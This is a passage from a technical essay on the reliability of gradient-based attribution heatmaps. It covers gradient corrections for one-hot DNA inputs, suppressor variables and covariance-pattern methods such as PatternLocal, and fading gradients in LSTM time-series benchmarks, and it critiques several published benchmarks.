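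The angle between the gradient and the plane where the four numbers add up to 1 measures how much of the gradient is unconstrained, and is 64 degrees in this example. In the trained convolutional networks, 5–15% of positions had angles above 60 degrees and 20–40% had angles above 30. Larger random starting weights produced larger unconstrained components. The same is true of a linear model, because gradient descent never changes the sum of a position's four weights, minus the bias, just as it never changes $w_1 - w_2$ for two equal inputs.

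### How much the correction helps

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction using 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. These contained known motifs, which are short patterns that proteins bind to, and the combination of motifs determined the class. They trained four kinds of convolutional network 50 times each. The correction improved the heatmaps on three measures for both plain gradients and IG.

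They call the improvement substantial, but *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021), an earlier version of the work, calls it "small, but significant". The geometry supports the more modest description. One of the measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two heatmaps point in the same direction. At any one position, the correction can raise it by at most 1 minus the cosine of the angle. The angles had a standard deviation of about 25 degrees at motif positions, and an angle of that size allows a gain of at most 0.09, compared with 0.5 for an angle of 60 degrees.

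Cosine similarity also could not have shown that the correction hurts. The correct scores were letter probabilities minus 0.25, which add up to zero at every position, so they have no component in the direction that the correction removes. Removing it shortens the gradient without reducing its overlap with the correct scores, so any positive similarity must rise or stay the same. The other two measures, which test whether letters inside motifs score higher than letters outside, are better evidence because the correction could have improved or worsened them.

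Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction, since it takes one line of code, but they warn that it is no "magic bullet" for other kinds of noise. Tests that replace one letter with another don't need the correction, because both sequences are valid. The data don't fully constrain the part of the gradient that remains after the correction either, because real letters occupy only four points of the plane, and no training sequence has a position that is half A and half C.

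With IG, a simpler way to avoid the problem is to use a baseline of ¼ for every letter instead of zeros. The four numbers then add up to 1 all along the path. From a baseline of zeros, they add up to 0 at the start and 1 at the end, so the path moves partly in the unconstrained direction. If the gradient in the example is constant, the scores at that position add up to 0.9 from zeros and to 0.4 from ¼, which matches the correction. Unlike subtracting the mean afterwards, the ¼ baseline also preserves completeness.

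All this applies to recurrent networks that read letters, including Hao's. Hao's input-gradient score for each letter is four times the mean of the gradient's entries at that letter, and the correction removes that mean. After the correction every score would be zero, including the misleading 0.87 for the c in acb. A useful heatmap would therefore have to show the gradient entry of the letter that is present.

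### The same projection on two equal inputs

For two equal inputs, the data never take the direction (1, −1). Removing that component from the gradient (0.7, 0.3) leaves (0.5, 0.5). Every network in the table of starting weights gets this same result, so the projection removes all trace of the random start. (With DNA the correction subtracts the mean, while here the mean is what remains, because the data leave out a different direction.)

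In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to images. They generated pictures of handwritten digits, each from 10 underlying numbers, so they knew which small changes to a picture's 1,024 pixels led to another realistic picture. They then split each heatmap into a part made of these realistic changes and a part at right angles to them. For a classifier with over 99% accuracy, the realistic part looked structured and the rest looked like scattered spots. Good predictions on new data do not guarantee that gradients line up with realistic changes, and under standard training the match got worse as the network fitted the labels more closely. On all six of their datasets, IG and gradient times input had a larger realistic part than the plain gradient.

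A structured heatmap can still misrepresent the network. If a network has weights (1, 0), the projection turns its gradient into (0.5, 0.5), which gives credit to an input the network ignores. Janzing and colleagues raise the same objection to conditional Shapley values. Someone checking whether a network uses a forbidden input should use the unprojected gradient, even though it varies with the random initialization.

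When inputs are nearly equal, the data still vary at least slightly in every direction, so someone has to decide how little variation justifies removing a direction. At a correlation of 0.99, the difference between two inputs accounts for only 0.5% of their total variation, but a target could still depend on it.

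## An input that carries only noise but improves the prediction

When inputs duplicate each other, the training data leave a network's weights partly undetermined. Correlated noise can instead force a network to put weight on an input that has no link with the target. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor because it helps to suppress noise in another input. Similarly, if a kitchen scale shows 30 grams when the pan is empty, that reading has nothing to do with how much flour someone is about to weigh, but subtracting it gives a more accurate result.

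### A recurrent example with two steps

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a linear classifier with one useful input and one suppressor. Their example becomes recurrent if the suppressor arrives first and the useful input second. (The sequence below is an invented version of it, and its figures are original calculations.)

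$$x_1 = e_1, \qquad x_2 = z + e_2$$

The target $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both noises are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. Step 1 is pure noise, so guessing $z$ from step 1 alone is right half the time. The sign of step 2 alone matches $z$ in 84.1% of sequences.

A linear network with one hidden unit can do better:

$$h_t = -0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_2 = x_2 - 0.8\,x_1 = z + (e_2 - 0.8\,e_1).$$

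The remaining noise has variance $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$, so its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. The sign of $h_2$ is correct in 95.2% of sequences.

For the sequence (1.5, 0.5), the probability that $z = +1$ is 73% given step 2 alone. But the 1.5 at step 1 means that the noise at step 2 is probably high too, at about 1.2, which leaves −0.7 for the signal. Given both steps, the probability of +1 drops to 2%. Step 1 is independent of the target, but it becomes informative once step 2 is known. Causality researchers call step 2 a collider because the target and the noise both affect it.

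The input gradient is −0.8 for step 1 and 1 for step 2. At (1.5, 0.5), IG from a baseline of zeros gives −1.2 and 0.5, so step 1 dominates the heatmap even though it carries no signal. The exact ACE of step 1 is also −1.2 if the range of forced values is symmetric around zero.

All of these scores describe the network correctly. Setting step 1 to zero reduces the accuracy to 84.1%, and replacing it with fresh noise reduces it to 78.3%. The network therefore uses step 1, even though step 1 has no link with the target. The GRU's third input was the reverse, strongly linked to the target but perhaps not used. Retraining wouldn't help, because no other ratio of the two weights predicts as well.

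### How large the suppressor's weight can be

The analysis by Wilming and colleagues allows any noise levels and any correlation. Let $s_u$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the useful input, $s_s$ that of the suppressor, and $c$ their correlation. The best classifier is linear, and its weights have the ratio

$$\frac{w_{\text{suppressor}}}{w_{\text{useful}}} = -\,c\,\frac{s_u}{s_s}.$$

In the two-step sequence this is −0.8. The suppressor's weight is zero when $c = 0$, because unrelated noise can't cancel the noise in the useful input. The weight grows as the suppressor's own noise gets weaker, because the classifier has to amplify it. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor's weight is about twice the useful input's. Wilming and colleagues conclude that keeping only the inputs with the largest weights doesn't protect against suppressors.

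Part of that factor of two comes from the choice of units. Recording the suppressor in units half as large would halve its weight without changing any prediction. Multiplying each weight by its input removes this effect. The suppressor's contribution to the output then has a standard deviation of $|c|\,s_u$, which is always smaller than the useful input's, $\sqrt{1+s_u^2}$. A suppressor can still dominate a single heatmap, as it does at (1.5, 0.5), but its contribution is smaller on average.

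### Multiplying the weights by the covariance

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging. They distinguished the weights, which describe how to extract a signal from the inputs, from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each input. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, restate the conversion from one to the other. For a single output it is

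$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{output})},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the two-step sequence, step 1 has variance 1, step 2 has variance 2 (1 from the signal and 1 from the noise), and their covariance is 0.8. The output has variance 1.36. So

$$a = \frac{1}{1.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.8\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

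The corrected score of step 1 is zero, and both scores match how the signal entered the data. Each entry of $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance between one input and the network's output. Step 1 has a covariance of +0.8 with the output through step 2 and −0.8 through its own weight, and these cancel.

The cancellation depends on the weights being optimal. If training stopped at a recurrent weight of −0.6, the covariance between step 1 and the output would be 0.2, and the corrected heatmap would show some importance for step 1.

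Like conditional Shapley values, the correction gives credit to inputs that the network ignores. For two identical inputs with variance 1 and a network with weights (1, 0), the product $\Sigma_x w$ is (1, 1). The correction therefore couldn't have shown whether the GRU used its third input.

### Which methods give a suppressor zero

Wilming and colleagues derive the scores that a range of popular methods give the suppressor. The table applies several of their definitions to the two-step sequence, with weights of −0.8 and 1. The first four rows are for the sequence (1.5, 0.5), and the last three are averages over all sequences. The gradient is the same for every sequence.

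| Score | Step 1 (only noise) | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | −0.8 | 1 |
| IG from zeros, or marginal Shapley value | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | −0.59 | −0.11 |
| Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.34 | +0.43 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the step | 1.28 | 3.28 |
| Rise in squared error after setting the step to 0 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Covariance with the output | 0 | 1.36 |

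Like the covariance, a few other measures are zero for the suppressor. The marginal plot shows the mean output among examples where the input has a given value. For step 1 this mean is always zero, because the expected value of step 2 rises by 0.8 for every unit of step 1 and the network subtracts exactly that amount. FIRM measures the spread of the same mean, so it is zero too. PatternAttribution, which builds the covariance pattern into layer-wise relevance propagation, also assigns the suppressor zero relevance in the linear case. LIME, however, fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one example, so it recovers roughly the original weights and highlights the suppressor.

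(The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for IG contains squared inputs, which is a mistake for a linear model. The score is simply the weight times the distance from the baseline. Their conclusion survives, since this is non-zero unless the suppressor happens to equal its baseline value.)

They attribute the successes to the use of training data, including its correlations, but this can't fully explain them, because conditional Shapley values use the same correlations and still give step 1 a score of −0.59. That score averages over the two orders in which the steps can be added, and step 1 becomes informative when step 2 is added first. The successful methods evaluate each input separately, without measuring what it adds to the others.

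Another Shapley method, which divides up the share of the target's variance that a model explains, shows the same split. When the model is refitted for every subset of inputs, step 2 alone explains 50% and both steps together explain 73.5%, so step 1 gets some of the credit. When only the full model is used, the method multiplies each input's weight by its correlation with the target, so step 1, the suppressor, gets zero because it is uncorrelated with the target.

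### Two benchmarks with artificial images

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class changed the brightness of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A random disturbance affected the upper left and upper right corners together. The upper right is unrelated to the class, but a classifier can use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left. Weaker correlated noise covered the whole image. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, whose accuracy was nearly perfect at the strongest signal.

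Each method was rated by how often it scored a pixel linked to the class above one that was not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and the permutation tests levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, while the covariance pattern, FIRM and PatternAttribution came close to 1. The permutation tests and relevance propagation even gave the upper right corner, which contains no class signal, much higher scores than the lower left, where the signal is nearly undisturbed.

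The benchmark favored the winning methods because it defines the right answer by an input's link with the class, and when a classifier is accurate, an input's covariance with the output is nearly its covariance with the class. PatternAttribution's heatmaps for individual images also closely matched its average heatmap over the whole dataset and hardly resembled the images they were meant to explain. Heatmaps that vary so little can't help much in explaining the classifier's individual decisions.

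Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to images of 64 by 64 pixels and to problems that a linear classifier mostly can't solve. Each image contains T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, on a noisy background:

| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T in the upper left or an L in the lower right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but multiplied with the background |
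| Moving | A T or an L, shifted and rotated at random |
| XOR | Both shapes are present, each bright or dark, and the class depends on whether they match |

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so background pixels next to a shape become suppressors for the pixels inside the shape. Consistent with this, logistic regression on the linear task reached 89.7% accuracy with independent noise and 100.0% with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed images.

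Clark and colleagues compared sixteen heatmap methods on three kinds of classifier. Smoothed noise usually led to worse heatmaps, with more of the total score outside the shapes. No method was best overall. PatternAttribution and the related method PatternNet did well in the linear task and best of all in XOR, where both shapes always appear in the same places. They did poorly in most other non-linear cases.

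Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the shapes separately for each background so that classifiers could learn the task, which makes the backgrounds harder to compare. In the multiplicative task, the strength was 0.64 for independent noise and 0.04 for smoothed noise, so a difference in heatmaps could come from either the strength of the shapes or the correlation in the noise. In XOR, the strength was 0.1 for both backgrounds, which makes that task the better test of correlation.

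On smoothed backgrounds, an ordinary edge-detection filter beat nearly every heatmap method in the moving and XOR tasks. Clark and colleagues take this as a failure of the heatmap methods, but I think it also counts against the benchmark. The filter uses only the image, so its output is the same whatever the classifier has learned. It scores well because smoothing leaves only the shapes with sharp edges. The benchmark therefore measures how well a heatmap finds the shape, which may not be what the classifier responds to.

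### PatternLocal and its neighbourhoods

The covariance correction needs one set of weights for all inputs, which a non-linear network doesn't have. Gjølbye and colleagues extend it with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model to the network around the example of interest, as LIME does, and so obtains local weights $w$. It then applies the linear model to the training data, giving more weight to examples near the one in question, and computes

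$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}(x,\; w^{\top}x)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(w^{\top}x) + \lambda}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when few training examples are nearby. Apart from $\lambda$ and the weighting, the formula is the same as the 2014 correction.

They illustrate it with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent. The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier looks at the sign of

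$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2,$$

so it needs the suppressor $x_3$ to remove the disturbance $d$ from both other inputs. Where $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is proportional to (−1, 1, 2), and the suppressor has the highest score. Multiplying by the covariance matrix of the data turns this into (−1, 1, 0).

But the derivation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, whereas the method uses the covariance near the example, which can be very different. In a small neighbourhood the inputs vary almost independently, so the covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and multiplying by it only rescales the raw weights. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ all have a standard deviation of 1 and the neighbourhood is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the suppressor still scores as much as $x_2$. Widening the neighbourhood to a standard deviation of 3 reduces the suppressor's score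 to a fifth of $x_2$'s, and widening it to 10 reduces it to about 2% (these are original calculations). A neighbourhood wide enough to bring the suppressor's score close to zero covers nearly all the data, so only the method's weights are then local.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal did much better than the other methods in the XOR and moving tasks, except that edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise. The most useful experiment varied the correlation while holding the signal fixed, which the GRU experiment didn't do. It gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise without changing the strength of the XOR shapes. As the share of smoothed noise rose, the other methods got worse and PatternLocal stayed about the same.

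The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions, where the classifier had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The distance in the table measures how far the heatmap's scores must move to reach the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside lesions, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
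|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| IG | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

On the scans, PatternLocal outperformed existing methods on only one measure, and only after all but the highest scores were discarded. With all scores included, IG was better on both measures. Gjølbye and colleagues nevertheless write that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. They attribute IG's lead to the large image patches that PatternLocal and LIME used here, which spread moderate scores over areas without lesions, and they argue that people look mainly at the highest scores anyway. IG's average of 54% is also unstable, because its scores varied widely between scans.

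Tuning gave PatternLocal a further advantage. For each method with adjustable settings, the tuning ran 200 trials and kept the settings that came closest to the known answer on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four such settings, IG had two, and several other methods had none. Real scans have no known answer to tune on, and the width of PatternLocal's neighbourhood can determine whether the suppressor disappears.

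The method also needs representative training data in which each input plays the same role in every example. Gjølbye and colleagues expect this to hold for standardised medical images but not for ordinary photographs. It would probably hold for time series that start at a fixed event, such as a plane's touchdown, but it would not for sentences, since the third word of one has little in common with the third word of another.

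### Removing the correlation first

Another approach is to transform the inputs before training so that they are no longer correlated, which is called whitening. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether this removes the influence of suppressors in a two-input problem and on the smoothed backgrounds of XAI-TRIS.

In the two-step sequence, the effect of whitening depends on the kind used. Sequential whitening subtracts from each step what the earlier steps predict, so the second input becomes $x_2 - 0.8x_1$. A network can then ignore step 1 and still reach 95.2%. Step 1 still matters, but the subtraction now happens during data preparation, where the heatmap doesn't show it. Symmetric whitening, which changes both inputs as little as possible, leaves the first with a weight of about −0.37 relative to the second. This weight is no longer a false alarm by any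 standard, because the new first input contains some of step 2 and is therefore linked to the target.

### Whether importance requires a link with the target

In the benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They base this on how people read heatmaps. When a heatmap highlights a brain region as important for predicting a disease, readers usually assume the region is involved in the disease.

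They give the example of a blood marker, or some other physiological measurement, whose normal level differs between men and women although the disease is equally common in both. A good classifier subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. A clinician who knows that sex is unrelated to the disease may make the opposite mistake and decide that the classifier is unreliable, when it is making a sensible correction.

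The opposing view, which follows from Janzing and colleagues' case for explaining the algorithm, is that the classifier does use the patient's sex, so a heatmap that scores it at zero misdescribes the classifier. The difference matters in practice if, for example, someone replaces the sensor behind the two-step sequence with one whose noise is independent from step to step. The network still subtracts 0.8 times the first reading, which now adds noise, and its accuracy falls from 95.2% to 78.3%. An engineer could have seen from the weight of −0.8 that the network relies on step 1, but not from the corrected score of zero.

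Wilming and colleagues accept that influence on the output can be useful for debugging, but object that it is insufficient without the distribution of the training data, since correlated inputs cannot vary independently in practice. The objection is fair, because one cannot tell from a weight of −0.8 whether the network is cancelling noise or has found a real negative link with the target. But this justifies reporting the input's association with the target alongside its influence, rather than replacing one score with the other.

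| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Where should a researcher look for signs of the disease? | Association with the target |
| Do the classifier's decisions depend on the recorded sex? | Influence on the output |
| What happens if a sensor fails or its noise changes? | Influence on the output |
| Can the hospital stop measuring this input? | Retraining without it |

Neither the association score nor the influence score shows whether an input is needed for accurate prediction. Testing this requires dropping the input and retraining. In the two-step sequence, retraining without the suppressor lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points, even though the suppressor has no association with the target. Dropping a duplicated input may not lower accuracy at all, even if its association and influence are both strong.

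A more basic problem with the proposed definition is that it makes the shapes in the XOR task as unimportant as the background. Every pixel of the T is bright in half of the images of each class and dark in the other half, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The ground truth in this task therefore disagrees with the definition, although Clark and colleagues state that it agrees. It marks the shapes as important only because Clark and colleagues also accept inputs that carry the class by design. Wilming and colleagues foresaw this problem for images in which the class lies only in the relations between pixels, and left it to future work. They also suggest showing only inputs that have both an association with the class and an influence on the prediction, but this would leave the heatmap empty in the XOR task.

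*cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring importance one input at a time is not enough. It defines a suppressor causally, as an input connected to the target through a collider, and allows that input to be informative by itself too. A causal definition can distinguish inputs that association alone cannot. In the example with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$, none of the three inputs is associated with the class by itself, but $s_1$ and $s_2$ together determine the class and $d$ does not. Applying such a definition requires knowing or assuming how the inputs and the target were generated.

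*Feature salience* (2026) questions whether either standard describes what heatmaps show in practice. It argues that a feature's score depends more on its visual prominence than on its usefulness for the task. For example, a watermark printed over an object may be unrelated to the object's class. The best classifier would still use the watermark to infer what lies underneath, but its sharp edges might give it a high score regardless of that use. These explanations can be hard to tell apart when the important object is also the most conspicuous one, as the success of the edge filter on XAI-TRIS shows.

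## Trained recurrent networks on artificial time series

In a recurrent network, an input's position in time can affect its score even when no inputs are correlated. The earliest step scored highest in the GRU experiment, but Ismail and colleagues found in a 2019 study of LSTMs that heatmaps gave higher scores to the last few steps, wherever the useful inputs were.

### Signal at the start, in the middle or at the end

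The artificial sequences have 100 steps and 100 channels, which are the measurements taken at each step. Each cell (one channel at one step) contains normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Within a block of cells, 1 is added for one class and subtracted for the other. The block lies in steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100. The heatmaps show the absolute value of the input gradient.

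| Network | Accuracy: early, middle, late | Overlap score: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 98.6%, 100% | 0.000, 0.000, 0.019 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.048, 0.048, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.103, 0.124, 0.110 |

The plain LSTM did little better than guessing on the early block. It had not learned to use that block, so its heatmap correctly left it dark. Only the middle block supports the claim that LSTM heatmaps miss inputs the network uses, because there the LSTM was 98.6% accurate and still had an overlap score of zero.

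The overlap score is a weighted Jaccard similarity. It compares the heatmap's score in each cell with the absolute value of the input, noise included, and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. A copy of the input's absolute values would therefore score a perfect 1, even though it contains no information about the network. An ideal heatmap, with ones in the block and zeros elsewhere, would score only about 0.23 even if the block filled 30 steps of all 100 channels, so the input-cell network's 0.103 is better than it looks.

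A second measure divides the total error across all cells by the number of cells in the block, so a blank heatmap scores exactly 1 and lower is better. The LSTM scored 1.006, 1.003 and 0.985. The input-cell network scored 0.914, 0.891 and 0.903, only slightly better than a blank heatmap.

### How the gradient fades along the memory cell

An LSTM's hidden state is $h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the memory cell and $o_t$ the output gate. Suppose the effects that pass through the recurrent weights have already died out. A small change in the cell then shrinks by the forget gate at every step and passes the output gate once, at the end:

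$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T\,(1-\tanh^2 c_T)\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s .$$

The early block ends 70 steps before the end of the sequence and the middle block 30 steps before it. With a constant forget gate, the product is:

| Forget gate | After 30 steps | After 70 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $9\times10^{-10}$ | $8\times10^{-22}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.0006 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

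The approximation by Ismail and colleagues, quoted in the first section, exaggerates the fading because it includes the factor $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)$ at every step. It treats a change in the hidden state as an equal change in the memory cell, although the cell must have changed more to produce it. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a cell value of 0.5, their approximation gives about $2\times10^{-29}$ after 70 steps, whereas the product of the forget gates is 0.49. Fading therefore depends on what the gates have learned and need not occur in every LSTM.

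Training depends on the same product. If the weights start near zero, the forget gate starts near 0.5, so almost no learning signal reaches the early block. This could explain why the LSTM never learned that task.

Information from the middle block survived at least 30 steps of noise. If the LSTM latches, its gradient with respect to that block is correctly near zero, even though replacing the whole block would change the answer.

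### Input-cell attention

To shorten the route from early inputs to the output, Ismail and colleagues let every step read all the inputs so far. If $X_t$ is the table of inputs up to step $t$, the LSTM receives $M_t$ in place of $x_t$:

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^{\top})\big), \qquad M_t = A_tX_t .$$

Each row of $A_t$ contains one weight per time step, and the weights in a row add up to 1. In the experiments, the rows of $M_t$ were averaged, so each step received a single weighted average of the inputs so far. If the last step weights all 100 inputs equally, each input reaches the output directly at 1% of full strength, which is 16 times what a forget gate of 0.9 leaves after 70 steps. Adding attention to only the last ten steps slowed the fading but did not stop it.

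By contrast, the self-attention in the table combines hidden states after the LSTM has computed them. It also reached 100% accuracy on all three blocks, with lower overlap scores. On data where the block moved from example to example, it reached 100%, while input-cell attention reached 77.6%.

These networks differ from the plain LSTM, so their clearer heatmaps don't prove that the LSTM's heatmap misdescribed the LSTM. An experiment with brain scans comes closer to proving it. The scans cover 38 steps of people gambling or doing a memory task, followed by 10 steps of rest. More than 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring tenth of inputs came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, but removing the tenth that scored highest for the input-cell network lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM's own heatmap had missed inputs that affected its accuracy more.

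The paper treats the rest period as uninformative because networks trained on it alone did no better than chance. But a suppressor, an input that helps only by removing noise from other inputs, would also give that result. For example, if a slow drift in the signal continues from the task into the rest period, an LSTM could use the rest period to estimate the drift and subtract it from the task signal. The drop of only 2% suggests that any such use was minor.

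### A benchmark of seventy datasets

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, extended these tests to ten layouts of the informative cells, on a grid of 50 steps and 50 channels. Seven processes generate the background for each layout:

- normal noise
- two autoregressive processes, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus new noise
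- a non-linear autoregressive process
- a sine wave with noise
- a sine wave with random amplitude and frequency
- a Gaussian process

The channels are independent of one another. As before, the informative cells get a shift of +1 or −1 depending on the class, except in two layouts where the class determines the position of the shifted cells.

The benchmark applies ten heatmap methods to four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the sequence instead of carrying a hidden state. It reports results only for networks with over 95% accuracy, which avoids the problem with the early block.

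The replacement test selects the highest-scoring cells that together hold a given share of the total score, overwrites them with fresh background, and measures the accuracy. Because the designers know the background process, the altered sequences stay close to the training data. The benchmark then compares the selected cells with the informative ones, using scores $R$ in place of counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{\text{selected, informative}} R}{\sum_{\text{selected}} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{selected, informative}} R}{\sum_{\text{informative}} R}.$$

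Suppose two informative cells score 0.5 and 0.1 and two noise cells score 0.3 and 0.1. Selecting the top two cells gives a precision of 0.5/0.8, or 0.63, and a recall of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Counting cells instead of summing their scores would give ½ for both. The published figures are the areas under the precision and recall curves as the selected share grows.

No heatmap method was clearly best. The kind of network made the largest difference, and for LSTMs, masking the cells selected by the heatmap reduced accuracy about as fast as masking cells at random.

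*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021), a follow-up that used ten of the datasets, reports numerical results for the LSTM. When the informative cells formed a 30 by 30 block in the middle, the gradient heatmap's precision was 0.280 lower than that of randomly shuffled scores. Shuffled scores should have a precision of at most 0.36, the share of informative cells, so the LSTM's was at most about 0.08. Fading can explain a result worse than chance, because the scores collect at the end of the series, where a centred block leaves ten steps of pure noise.

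### The right step but the wrong channels

The heatmaps in the benchmark often picked out the informative time steps but gave high scores to nearly all channels at those steps. Ismail and colleagues say the exact mathematical mechanism is an open question.

Shared weights partly explain why gradient heatmaps of recurrent networks can mislead. In a plain network with one hidden unit, the gradient for channel $i$ at step $t$ is a product $a_t w_i$, where $a_t$ depends only on the step and $w_i$ is the channel's input weight. If the weights of two channels are 1 and 0.8, their gradients have that ratio at every step, even if the signal is in one channel early on and in the other later. The heatmap correctly shows the network's sensitivity, since the network would respond to a change in either channel. Networks with more units and gates can vary the ratio from step to step.

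A network can also do well on this task without separating the channels. With normal noise and a 30 by 30 block, the sum of all 2,500 cells has a mean of +900 or −900 and a standard deviation of 50, so a network that only adds up the cells would almost never make a mistake. Even with a 15 by 15 block, the mean is 4.5 standard deviations from zero, and the sum has the wrong sign about three times in a million. Moving the block makes the task no harder for this network, because the sum doesn't depend on the block's position.

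### Temporal saliency rescaling

The benchmark's remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores steps first and channels second. To get a step's relevance, it sets all channels at that step to zero, recomputes the heatmap, and adds up the absolute changes in the scores. For steps whose relevance exceeds a threshold, it does the same with one channel at a time. A cell's final score is its step's relevance times its channel's relevance.

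Without a threshold, a 50 by 50 grid requires 2,550 heatmaps. If only a tenth of the steps pass the threshold, the grid requires 300. Scoring steps and channels separately requires 100.

| TCN heatmap | Precision, middle block | Recall, middle block | Precision, moving block | Recall, moving block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| Gradient, rescaled | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

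These figures are for the TCN, so they don't show how much rescaling helps an LSTM. Rescaling also changes the heatmap to show where an input changes the network's sensitivity, which isn't necessarily where it changes the output. In a linear network, for example, the gradient is the same for every input, so setting a step to zero doesn't change the gradient heatmap, and the rescaled heatmap is blank.

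In the text, the second stage masks a channel at one step, but the formula in the printed algorithm masks it at every step. The formula therefore gives all steps above the threshold the same relative channel scores, which suits a rectangular block but not a signal that moves between channels.

### Ground truth from the data and from the network

Like the first three inputs of the GRU, the informative cells are redundant because they share the class shift. With normal noise, any two of them have a correlation of ½. One cell identifies the class in 84.1% of examples, and the average of nine cells does so in 99.87%. A 30 by 30 block contains 900 such cells, so very different networks can classify equally well. The table shows original calculations for three linear networks with normal noise.

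| Cells that the network adds up | Accuracy | Share of marked cells in a faithful gradient heatmap | Share of the heatmap's score inside the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 informative cells | 99.87% | 1% | 100% |
| All 900 informative cells | nearly 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 2,500 cells | nearly 100% | 100% | 36% |

A ground truth based on the data marks the 900 cells. Only the second network's heatmap matches it, although all three heatmaps are faithful. The third has about the same precision as a random heatmap because its network responds to noise in every channel.

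Ismail and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that a network may not need all the informative cells, and they include smaller blocks to reduce redundancy, though in the follow-up even these contain 225 informative cells. They also say that high recall may be undesirable when someone wants a sparse explanation, and that masking may leave accuracy unchanged because the network can use other cells.

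Weighting by score reduces the penalty for using few cells. An informative cell with a score of zero adds nothing to the denominator of the recall formula, so the 891 cells that the first network doesn't use don't lower its recall. But recall then no longer measures how much of the block a heatmap highlights. In all three networks, selecting half of the total score gives a recall of about ½.

Other tests count cells. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* treats the designed features as a yes-or-no mask and measures the area under the precision–recall curve. Summed in steps, that area is 0.37 for the nine-cell network's faithful heatmap and 0.36 for a random one.

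The autoregressive backgrounds add suppressors, which are cells that carry no class signal but help remove noise from cells that do. Once such a series has settled, its noise has variance 5.3, so the first shifted cell in a block identifies the class in only 66.9% of examples. The cell just before the block has no shift, but subtracting 0.9 times its value from the shifted cell's value removes most of the noise and raises the accuracy to 84.1%. A good network should therefore use the earlier cell, but the benchmark counts the heatmap score on that cell as an error.

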